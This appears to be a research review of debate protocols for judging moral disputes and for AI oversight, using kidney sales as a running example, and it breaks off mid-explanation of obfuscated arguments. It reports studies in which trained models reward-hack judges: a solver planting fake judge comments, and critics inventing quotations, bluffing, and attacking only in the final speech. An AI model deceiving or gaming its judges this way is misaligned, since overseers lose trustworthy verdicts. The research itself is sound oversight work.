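# Debate rules meant to favor reasons over rhetoric in moral disputes

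## Why anyone writes rules for moral debates

In a moral debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers to a question about what is right, owed or permitted, and a third party decides between them. Versions of this format are used in courts, student ethics competitions, citizens' assemblies and, since 2018, research on how people might supervise artificial intelligence. People use it in the hope that hearing both sides argue will bring out the better case, but one side may win because its advocate is better at arguing.

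Factual disputes have a partial safeguard against rhetoric winning over reasons. If two engineers disagree about whether a bridge will carry a lorry, a judge may side with the wrong one, but someone can load the bridge afterwards. No such test can show whether it is morally permissible for a country to let people sell a kidney, so neither the judge nor anyone else can check the verdict that way. When a fluent speaker beats a halting one, people can't tell from the verdict alone whether the fluent speaker also had the better case.

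In this report, a debater is a human or machine that argues for one side. The judge, who may be one person, a panel or a model, gives the verdict and may know less than the debaters. The debate protocol sets who speaks, in what order, with what material, and how the judge decides. A reason is a consideration that bears on whether the conclusion is correct or justified. Rhetoric means features of selection or presentation that influence the verdict without adding support for the conclusion. Calling something rhetoric is not a criticism here, because even a speaker with excellent reasons has to choose an order, a tone and an example, and may lose by choosing badly.

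The line between reasons and rhetoric is not always clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sale of Human Organs* includes the philosopher Simon Rippon's argument that a legal market in kidneys would harm poor people by exposing them to pressure to pay their bills with an organ. One debater might say, "Once kidneys have a legal price, creditors can press people in debt to sell, and that pressure harms even those who refuse." Another might make the same point with a story: "Maria is two months behind with the rent. On Friday her landlord tells her what the clinic pays for a kidney. She says no, but he will be back next Friday."

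A strict listener would object that the second version adds only a name and dates. One invented tenant is no evidence of how many landlords would behave like this, and the other side could as easily have invented a father who sells a kidney to pay for his child's operation. Another listener might admit that she had accepted "harms even those who refuse" without understanding what the harm was until she heard the story. How bad a harm is bears on whether the law should permit it, so for her the story supplied part of the reason. The two disagree about whether the story added support, and the definitions cannot settle that. Anyone who writes a rule against rhetoric has to decide what counts as rhetoric, and may exclude some reasons in doing so.

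### The 2018 proposal

Much of the recent interest in debate rules comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a proposal that starts from a problem in training AI systems. People can demonstrate some tasks for a system to learn. They can't demonstrate others but can recognise success when they see it, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. For still other tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, which makes human approval unreliable.

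The proposed remedy was to have a second system look for flaws in the first system's answer. Two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a human reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information as the winner. The game is zero-sum, and both systems learn by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do. Unlike a barrister, a debater may choose its side and may even agree with its opponent.

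"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with the choice of a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, but now has to weigh only the last one, without comparing beaches, fares or weather. If both debaters are strong and each picks the line of argument most likely to win, the one they argue is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue.

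All this rests on the paper's central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A counting example shows why someone might believe it. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ, a range too large for the judge to search. She must also state the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about n rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Bob can therefore expose any false total, but he has no error to point to if Alice's counts are true.

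Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to make the general point. Their judge, H, has limited computing time (polynomial in the length of the question q). If one system offers an answer x and the judge checks it, the pair can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H accepts (q, x)", a class known as NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts (q, x, y)". With a polynomial number of alternating moves, the class grows to PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The result assumes perfect play and an error-free judge, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

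Their one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. A third program, the judge, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. When shown six random pixels instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. After a debate, the honest side won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance. It won 74.4 per cent of the time if the liar could switch digits during the game, so the rule requiring the liar to commit accounted for about half the gain over random pixels.

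Every dispute in that game ends in a pixel, which neither debater can fake. A moral debate may end in a statement such as "nobody should be paid for that", which a judge can accept or reject but cannot test. Irving and colleagues wrote that one could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions, and they wondered whether debate could talk people out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They also described a judge who holds on to Bob's one emotionally convincing point after Alice has shown that another of his points was misleading. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement for a general audience, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses and acknowledges that people may be poor judges who believe what they want to believe.

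### Learning values by asking people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, partly because they are hard to separate from facts. For example, a system can apply a rule that mentions gender only if it can recognise gender, and some commercial classifiers that misclassified 1 per cent of white men misclassified up to 34 per cent of black women. The alternative is to ask people many questions about which of two actions or outcomes is better, and to train a system on the answers.

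However, direct answers are poor data because people answer quickly and with biases. They also lack the medical and legal knowledge needed to judge a malpractice question, and they cannot work out the best transit system for a city in their heads. Irving and Askell therefore wanted to ask which option a person prefers in light of some argument. They want the answer she would give if someone had pointed out her biases and she had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term philosophers more often use for adjusting principles and particular judgements to fit each other. Irving and Askell doubt that it is well defined for real people. They also set aside whether anything is good independently of what humans think. They would count a verdict as a success if people would stand by it on reflection, but a moral realist would not accept this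 as proof that the verdict is true.

When a question comes with an argument, the answer people give can depend on the skill of whoever wrote the argument. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. Debaters help a judge who gives up a bias once someone exposes it, but a judge who likes to hear the bias confirmed will do worse with them, because they can win by confirming it. Irving and Askell's intuition was that a threshold of judging ability separates these outcomes, but they did not claim to know which side of it people are on.

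Rhetoric is a more serious problem when the debaters are more capable. A system that learns from human approval may have no notion of truth apart from whatever answers people rate highest, so it can produce plausible falsehoods without intending to deceive. For example, Irving and Askell describe a system that learns to put policy arguments in coded racial language because they sound more convincing that way. Irving and colleagues had answered part of this worry by running both debaters on the same model, so that neither is more skilled than the other. But equal skill doesn't help when the judge has a weakness that favours one answer, because both debaters will look for it and only the one defending that answer can use it. Debating systems might also get far more practice than people do. A barrister has one career to learn what moves juries, whereas Irving and Askell could not rule out training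 on tens of millions of short interactions with people.

Designers also can't simply reward both systems for honesty. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and that two systems with a shared reward could settle on the same lie. Designers therefore have to work on the judge and the protocol. Irving and Askell asked whether calm, factual debates would be easier to judge than emotional ones, but said the opposite might be true. Researchers have since measured how much style influences judges in a debate.

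In 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so the two proposed using human debaters instead. Language models can now do it, but experimenters still can't tell whether a debate reached the right answer unless they know that answer, and on most value-laden questions they don't. Sometimes they know part of it. Bertrand and Mullainathan had answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning each a White-sounding or African American-sounding name, and the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name should not matter. If employers argued the case first and the gap in reply rates shrank, that would count as an improvement.

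### Should a country allow people to sell a kidney?

Whether people should be allowed to sell a kidney is a current question with the features that make moral debates hard to judge. The American Kidney Fund (2026) reports that over 97,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney and that 11 die waiting each day. US law has forbidden payment for kidneys since 1984. Iran is the only country where living people may legally sell an organ, according to *Kidney Sales*, undated course notes from the University of Colorado.

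Hardly any serious advocate of paying for kidneys wants an open market. Erin and Harris proposed a single public buyer that would pay a reasonably generous price, deal only with residents of one territory and allocate kidneys by clinical need, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The economist Alvin Roth has suggested a similar scheme for the United States, with savings on dialysis covering the payments, according to in.gr's *Πάνω από 500.000 άνθρωποι σε αιμοκάθαρση στις ΗΠΑ* (2026). A milder bill in the U.S. Congress, the *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), would give people who donate a kidney without naming a recipient a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2687 (119th) Bill Overview*.

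Suppose two debaters argue over the Erin and Harris scheme. Some of what they say will consist of empirical premises, which describe how the world is and are open to evidence:

- Legal sale would save lives by bringing in kidneys that nobody now gives. Opponents reply that it would not work, or that other reforms, such as presumed consent to donation after death, would work better.
- Selling a kidney is fairly safe under proper medical care. Britain's transplant service puts the donor's risk of death after the operation at about 1 in 3,000, and the risk of significant disease in the remaining kidney below 1 in 200.
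- Payment would drive out free donation, because people feel less obliged to give what others sell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is doubtful, since living donors accounted for only 16 per cent of US organ donations in 2021. That reply does not cover donors who have died, who supply about three quarters of American kidneys.

Other premises are normative, that is, about what is good, right, owed or permitted:

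- Competent adults may do as they please with their own bodies, and this includes selling a part.
- Consent that a person gives because she is poor is still valid consent. Janet Radcliffe Richards compares the seller to a cancer patient who agrees to a nasty treatment for want of anything better. Critics answer that cancer is nobody's doing, while poverty can be the result of injustice.
- It is permissible to pay someone to run a bodily risk. Julian Savulescu's example is the deep-sea diver who earns extra for the danger.

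Even if evidence settled all three empirical premises in favour of sale, the debate would go on, because someone who rejects the premise about consent would still want the ban.

The word "exploitation" is a thick term, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts such terms with thin ones like "wrong". Calling an act selfish, for example, condemns it but also conveys that the agent put herself first. People disagree about what "exploitation" describes. It can mean an unfair exchange, which a generous fixed price might remedy, or the wrongful use of a person, which a higher price does not obviously put right. Some philosophers hold that no one is exploited unless their consent is defective. A debater who shows that sellers get too little, and then says "exploitation", may leave the judge believing that she has proved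 the more serious charge.

People who design debates have proposed several kinds of rules for disputes like this one. Some protocols require debaters to break an argument into sub-claims that the judge can check one at a time. Others provide for cross-examination, in which each debater must answer the opponent's questions in front of the judge. Others have debaters state their empirical premises separately from their normative ones. Citation rules require a source for factual statements, and sometimes a quotation that software has matched against the original text. Some rules limit how far a debater may appeal to the judge's pity, fear or disgust. Scoring and judging rules set what earns points, who speaks first and last, and how many judges decide.

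## How to tell whether a rule works or only moves the persuasion

Suppose the organisers of a debate about kidney sales forbid emotional stories, and the more gifted speaker starts to lose. The rule may have made the debate fairer, or he may just not have found another way to win yet. Within a few months, he might be citing only the most alarming true cases.

A rule filters rhetoric if it lowers the total effect of rhetoric on verdicts, even after debaters have adapted. It displaces rhetoric if it blocks one means of persuasion but debaters regain the advantage through another. Most rules probably do some of each, so a test has to measure how much of the initial improvement remains once debaters have had time to adapt.

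### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. One side of a debate has better reasons, which give it a lead of 0.5 with the judge. Its opponent has one unit of extra persuasive skill, which gives him an advantage of 0.8 if he uses it on style and 0.6 if he uses it to select evidence. The margin, m, is the lead minus this advantage. The side with better reasons wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), a logistic curve that gives an even chance when m is zero.

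Without a rule, the opponent uses his extra skill on style. The better side's margin is then −0.3, and it wins about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent if the opponent had no extra skill.

Now a rule cuts the value of style to 0.1. If the opponent keeps his old habits, the margin rises to 0.4 and the better side wins about 60 per cent of the time, so the rule looks like an almost complete success. But if he switches to selection, which now works better for him, the margin falls to −0.1 and the better side wins only about 47.5 per cent of the time. The rule then raises the better side's win rate by 5 percentage points, rather than the 17 it seemed to add before he adapted. Testing the rule only on debaters who have not adapted will therefore overstate its benefit more than threefold.

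The effect of one rule can also depend on another. In this example, a rule that dealt only with selection would achieve nothing, because the opponent is already using style. Added to the rule about style, it would bring the better side back up to 60 per cent. An experimenter who tested the rules separately would find that the style rule adds 5 points and the selection rule adds none, although together they add 17. The 17-point gain also assumes that the opponent has no third channel, and a real debater usually has several.

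### Giving the same advantage to each side in turn

The example assumes that someone knows which side has the better reasons, which is what people disagree about in a moral debate. The skill-swap test does not require this knowledge. An experimenter gives the same persuasive advantage first to one side and then to the other, and measures how much verdicts shift toward the side that has it. If style makes no difference, each side wins as often with the advantage as without it.

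Applied to the invented example, the test gives these figures:

| | Better side wins when its opponent has the skill | Better side wins when it has the skill | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 43% | 79% | 18 points |
| Rule on style, old habits | 60% | 65% | 2 points |
| Rule on style, after adapting | 47.5% | 75% | 14 points |

The last column would be the same if the labels of the two sides were swapped, so nobody has to know which side is right to use it. It also shows when a rule has only moved the persuasion, as long as the debaters have adapted to the rule before the experimenter takes measurements.

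A low figure in that column does not by itself show that a rule works. A judge who tossed a coin would score zero, and a protocol so strict that nobody could explain an argument properly might too. Experimenters would also need to check that verdicts still depend on reasons. For example, they could remove an argument that both sides consider important from one side's case and see whether that side loses more often.

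In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran a swap of this kind on four detective stories. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a cocktail party. One language model correctly accused Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in carpets, and another wrongly accused Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. Each model recounted the facts, made its accusation and then rebutted the other's. Both had to stay within the facts of the story.

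The experimenters then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- Anchoring: the speaker kept returning to one fact and asked whether the other side's evidence outweighed it.
- Fallacy: the speaker used a faulty argument, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- Jargon: the speaker described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- Verbosity: the speaker went on for longer and gave an additional supporting reason.

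The study had 68 debates, made up of four originals and 64 created by applying each manipulation to each side of each story in two versions. The analysis covered 369 people, who each read one debate and chose the suspect they thought was guilty, with a 50-cent bonus for being right.

Verdicts shifted towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues define the shift as half the difference between the two arrangements, as in the table above, so moving the manipulation from one side to the other changed a side's chance of winning by about 17 points. The estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, and there was no evidence that one worked better than another.

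The 8.6 points are hard to interpret for two reasons. The verbose version contained an extra reason, so a judge who gave it weight was not necessarily making a mistake. The experimenters also screened the manipulations on six language models, and kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. The figure is therefore too high for an average piece of jargon, although a debater who wanted to win might well test arguments in the same way.

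The opponent's speeches stayed the same whatever the manipulated side did, so nobody pointed out the straw man or put the jargon into plain English, which is an opponent's job in a debate. A debater free to respond might have reduced the effect. The test also used only four stories, and other cases could give quite different results.

The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. The result therefore does not show that instructing judges to ignore persuasive language would work.

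Requiring debaters to stick to the facts of the story did not protect the judges. Three of the four manipulations added no evidence, so a judge who checked every factual statement in them against the story would have found nothing wrong.

Liu and colleagues needed to know the culprit to pay the bonuses and to work out how often people were right, but not to calculate the shift. A researcher could therefore use the same design for a moral question. They could write a plain debate about the Erin and Harris scheme for a single public buyer of kidneys, rewrite the case for it in the language of health economics, then do the same to the case against, and compare the verdicts. To test a rule, they would do this with and without the rule, after the debaters had adapted to it. The same method would work for a panel of judges.

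Such a test would need roughly 2,600 judges with the rule and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the rule had halved the effect. This estimate is based on the width of Liu and colleagues' interval.

The experimenter also has to decide that the advantage adds no support to the conclusion. Detective stories mostly avoid this difficulty, but in a moral debate people may disagree about what counts as support. One fallacy on Liu and colleagues' list is "moral equivalence", which means treating a minor wrong as comparable to a grave one. An opponent of kidney sales who says that buying an organ is no different from buying a person may be committing that fallacy, but she may also be stating her position. Whether the comparison is fair is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. Jargon and length are safer choices for a first experiment, because both sides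 can agree that they prove nothing.

### Rules designed on paper

Game theorists, who study how people act when the result depends on what others do, start by assuming that debaters will do whatever wins under the rules. They then ask which rules give the fewest wrong verdicts. Because they already assume that debaters adapt to the rules, any improvement they prove is filtering, at least within the model.

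Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, imagine a listener whose decision depends on five points. Each point favours one of two debaters, and the debater with at least three should win. Both debaters know which debater each point favours, but the listener does not. Debaters can't lie, and can only raise points in their own favour. The listener has time for only two arguments.

The five points can be split between the two debaters in 32 ways. Suppose the listener hears only one debater and accepts any two points as proof. She will be wrong in the 10 cases where he has exactly two. She does better if she divides the points into a group of three and a group of two, and requires the two points he presents to come from the same group. A debater with three or more points can always do this. A debater with exactly two can do it in only four of the 10 cases, so she makes four mistakes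 instead of 10.

If both debaters speak at once and give one argument each, the listener makes at least five mistakes. The minimum falls to three if the second debater speaks after the first, but only if the listener restricts which arguments count as a reply. Under one of the best rules, when the first debater raises point 1, the second can win only by answering with point 2. If he replies with point 4 instead, the listener can infer that point 2 is against him, so she learns about two points from one argument. The strength of a counterargument can therefore depend on which argument it answers, even though all the points have the same weight.

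People seem to argue a little like this already. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students how they would answer someone who had shown that education was getting worse in Bangkok, if they had time to mention only one city where it was improving. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although the question was about capitals in general. Of 58 other students, 69 per cent thought a report about Wednesday's television was a better reply to a report about Tuesday's than one about Thursday's would be. The surveys were small, and the two economists describe them as support for an intuition.

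The model works only if each point belongs to one side or the other. In the kidney debate, both sides cite the sellers' poverty. Advocates say that poor people most need the money, and opponents say that buyers can take advantage of them. Examining the facts won't show which side the point belongs to. Moral considerations also don't count equally. If consent given out of poverty is not valid, that single point may defeat four good ones about lives saved, and a listener who counts points will then get the answer wrong.

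Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, drop the requirement that a debate have only two arguments, but they still need arguments that someone can verify. Their example is a politician who wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. She asks two economists with opposite views for four historical examples each, and checks all eight. One economist has 32 examples to choose from and the other has only 8. Both can easily produce four, so she can't learn from the examples alone which outcome was more common.

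She can find out which economist has more examples by making an arbitrary demand. If she announces beforehand that she will be more impressed by countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify. More generally, she can publish a random ranking of every possible set of four examples and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 sets and the other can make 70, so the weaker case would win only about once in 500 debates.

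Heckett and Conitzer prove that the error under such a ranking is inversely proportional to the imbalance between the sides. If each debater also knows what the other could submit, a different random rule makes the error shrink faster as the imbalance grows. But deciding whether a flawless rule exists for a given debate is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. The politician must also publish her rule in advance and keep to it, however odd the result looks.

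This method works because history limits how many examples an economist can offer, but nothing comparable limits moral arguments. A resourceful debater can find thirty ways to argue that selling a kidney is degrading, each different enough to pass as a separate argument, while a less resourceful opponent finds only five arguments for a better conclusion. The politician's rule would then reward inventiveness, the advantage it was meant to neutralise. The rule could still help with the empirical premises in a moral debate. If the debaters disagree about whether payment drives out free donation, for instance, both sides could submit historical cases for checking.

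### Debaters who train against the judge

Real debaters adapt less perfectly than modeled ones, but researchers can watch language models adapt. In reinforcement learning, a system produces many responses and shifts towards those that score best. When the score is a judge's approval, the system may learn to win approval without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about a text. Half the assignments required a debater to defend a wrong answer. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the training, an encouraging early result. Consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer unopposed, produced no such gain.

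In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger model on competition-style mathematics. This model wrote a solution, and a smaller, fixed model judged whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, another copy of the trained model criticised the solution before the judge decided. The solver's score was r, the fraction of the judge's eight votes that went to it, and the critic's score was 1 − r. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

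Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its solutions called problems flawed and included comments written as if by the judge or the critic. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions did this. The solver's score rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept roughly their initial reliability for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was about 75 per cent, compared with 73 without a critic and 77 when the researchers trained it directly on the right answers.

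That success depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge mistook length for quality. Kenton and colleagues then limited each objection to between 50 and 150 words. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether it meant real or complex numbers. With 150 words, it turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate again. Some of the persuasion had moved from length to quibbles and emphasis, but the solver's accuracy held up, which suggests that these were less effective and that the limit removed more persuasion than it moved.

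The judge's ability mattered too. When the researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply repaired much of the damage, even though the solver used its turn to write in capitals and accuse the critic. Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. A critic instructed to confirm correct solutions often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic without that instruction.

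Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result with a similar design in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*. Their solver also became more accurate, and with a weak judge it improved more than a solver without a critic. But after about 50 rounds of training, the judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. In debates with four speeches, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the closing speech, when the solver could no longer answer.

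Wells and colleagues blame the protocol. Their critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right, and it always had the last word. They suggest penalising objections that the solver can show are spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but add that each fix might just lead to subtler tricks. Their figures come from a single training run for each protocol, and they had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the questions before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

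A solver that improves while its judge deteriorates may be acceptable to someone who wants a good mathematician, but people who hold a moral debate usually want the verdict, and they can't separately check whether the arguments got better. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones where no objective answer exists. They also found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question. If so, debaters might learn how to exploit those weaknesses on questions with known answers and then do the same on moral ones, but no one has tested this.

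Tests without adaptation can also make a rule look less useful than it is, because a safeguard against a trick may show no benefit until somebody starts using the trick. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports debates between untrained models on programming and logic problems. A critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, and allowing further replies made no measurable difference. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment with the weakened judge, however, the right of reply did help after the critic had learned to bluff.

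Testing rules for moral debates on trained debaters is harder when the judges are people. Each of Wells and colleagues' training runs needed around 50,000 verdicts, which a language model can easily supply but a human panel can't. An alternative that needs fewer human verdicts is to have a model write several versions of an argument, then show people only the one a model judge likes best. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) tried the selection step on ten programming problems, with up to twenty versions of each solution. Choosing the judge's favourite made the solver win more often but lowered its accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. But as Wells and colleagues point out, selection can only find tactics that an untrained model already uses occasionally. A critic that agrees in its first speech in order to attack in its last might never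 appear among twenty drafts, so a rule that passes this test could still fail against a trained debater.

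## Breaking an argument into claims that can be checked

A judge who hears a speech about kidney sales has to decide a large question all at once, and a fluent speaker can use the whole speech to sway that decision. Fluency should matter less if the debaters have to narrow their dispute to one small claim, such as whether a certain survey found sellers in worse health five years after the operation. Irving and colleagues' game with prime numbers used this kind of narrowing, and in 2019 a team at OpenAI tried to get people to do the same in ordinary language.

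*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges who knew less physics than the debaters to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the bar that high because they wanted honest debaters to have a clear and systematic advantage, and a small average gain over a baseline would not have shown one.

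At first, debaters could write whatever they liked. This format did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters dodged questions. When one honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges also struggled to keep track of which objections a debater had answered.

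The dishonest side also often controlled how the debate was framed, by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true. Honest debaters who spent their turns attacking such an argument seemed to do worse than those who made their own. The team reported these as impressions and gave no win rates.

### Rules for narrowing a dispute

The team then wrote rules that make the debaters settle on one point of disagreement, then on one point within that, and so on. This is called recursive debate, and each round goes as follows:

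1. Both debaters support their positions at the same time, each with two to four claims. The position and the claims together can't exceed 250 characters.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. An objection can concern one claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
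4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the debaters drop everything else.
5. When the debaters reach a fixed number of rounds, or have no challenged objections left, the judge decides the last round. The judge reads earlier rounds only for context, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Under these rules, an advocate in the kidney debate might argue that a public buyer would save lives because too few people donate, payment would bring in more donors, and patients live longer with a transplant than on dialysis. Her opponent objects that payment would drive away people who now donate for free. She challenges this, so they spend the next round on it. She replies that most kidneys come from people who have died, and he objects that families may refuse consent once the state pays living sellers. If she challenges that too, the judge may decide only whether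 families' consent has fallen where governments have paid sellers. The advocate's description of patients dying on the waiting list would then have no bearing on the verdict.

Like the game with prime numbers, the rules rely on the fact that a false conclusion can't follow from claims that are all true. An opponent who knows which claim is false can lead the debate to it, so a dishonest debater needs claims that survive close examination at every level. The character limit leaves hardly any room for stories, but it also makes precise wording difficult. The team relied on cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what they had meant.

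The team also told judges in these debates that exactly one debater was trying to be truthful and helpful, so the judges could vote against anyone they caught lying and assume that any claim both debaters accepted was true. Neither inference is safe in a moral debate, because two sincere people can defend opposite views on kidney sales, and a premise they both accept may be a shared prejudice.

An honest debater in a moral dispute might also lose because of one weak objection, even if the others are good. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue, and the whole debate could be decided on that objection. This rule is reasonable for a physicist, who ought to make only correct claims. But in the kidney debate, the opponent could be wrong about family consent and still have a decisive objection about exploitation.

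In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe several later changes to the rules. Debaters had to give up a little of their score to choose the next topic, so that nobody could keep returning to the same question. Every round also included the question of which answer was better given the claims so far, which let an honest debater challenge a misleading set of true claims. When debaters stated probabilities, they earned points for accuracy rather than for winning. If they were rewarded for winning, a debater who claimed to be 99.99 per cent certain would win 98 debates out of 100 against one who correctly said 98 per cent.

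### Judges who see only one step

A judge who reads several rounds can still carry a good impression of a debater from one round to the next. In 2020 Ought, a research organisation, tried a design that prevents this by showing each judge only one step of an argument.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built a claim tree to support it. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations from the review that supported it. At depth 2, the expert supported the main claim with sub-claims and each sub-claim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the case.

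For the depth-2 trees, some judges rated how likely the main claim was to be true if all its sub-claims were true. Others rated how likely a single sub-claim was to be true given the quotations. At least four people rated each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones.

| Depth | Accuracy | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted |
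|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 100% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 82% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 91% | 42% |

These figures look better than they should because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the best combination of which of a step's ratings to use and what pass mark to set. At depth 2, that meant using practically the lowest rating for each step and passing the step if that rating was above 23 per cent. With the middle rating and a pass mark of 75 per cent, accuracy at depth 2 dropped to 0.55. Ought says its results do not show whether depth 2 is better than depth 1. The results support the conclusion that judges did better with some evidence than with none, but not that splitting the argument into smaller pieces helped.

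Ought also examined the nine false claims that passed under an intermediate setting. In eight of the nine trees, judges had missed that important evidence was absent, and in eight a single step was too complicated. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the review emphasised the film's politics, that it described a politically charged reception, and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the sub-claims showed enthusiasm for its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation from the review could directly show what the argument lacked.

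The same method rejected 12 true claims. In six of them, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as when a film reviewer describes a decent woman's series of petty humiliations for a paragraph. The description leaves readers with a good opinion of the film, although no single sentence praises it. A moral case can also rest on accumulated detail, which raises the separate question of whether moral weighing can be divided into parts at all.

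Judges also tended to agree with whatever they read. The average rating was above 50 per cent for most steps, including steps that the experts had written to be false. That tendency helps whoever writes the steps. Ought did not compare skilled tree-builders with unskilled ones, so this experiment doesn't show whether one-step judging makes persuasive skill less important.

### Flaws that nobody can find

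Recursive debate works only if the opponent can say where an argument goes wrong. In their later physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often prevent this by using what they called an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw somewhere but contains so many hard steps that the opponent cannot find it.

Their simplest example is a particular 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that such a number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime and supports this by claiming that it has no factor below some value X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but doesn't know which. Whichever one she challenges, he splits that range in two and makes the same pair of claims again. Twenty rounds of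 splitting would divide all the candidates into about a million ranges, at most two of which would contain a factor. The range the judge finally checks will almost certainly contain none, so the dishonest debater will win.

A judge who knows that factoring is hard might be suspicious of this argument. Barnes and Christiano found the physics examples more worrying. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, and these looked no different from honest ones.

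They give a general recipe, which is easiest to follow in logical form. Let F be a false conclusion, and let A be any related proposition that has an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

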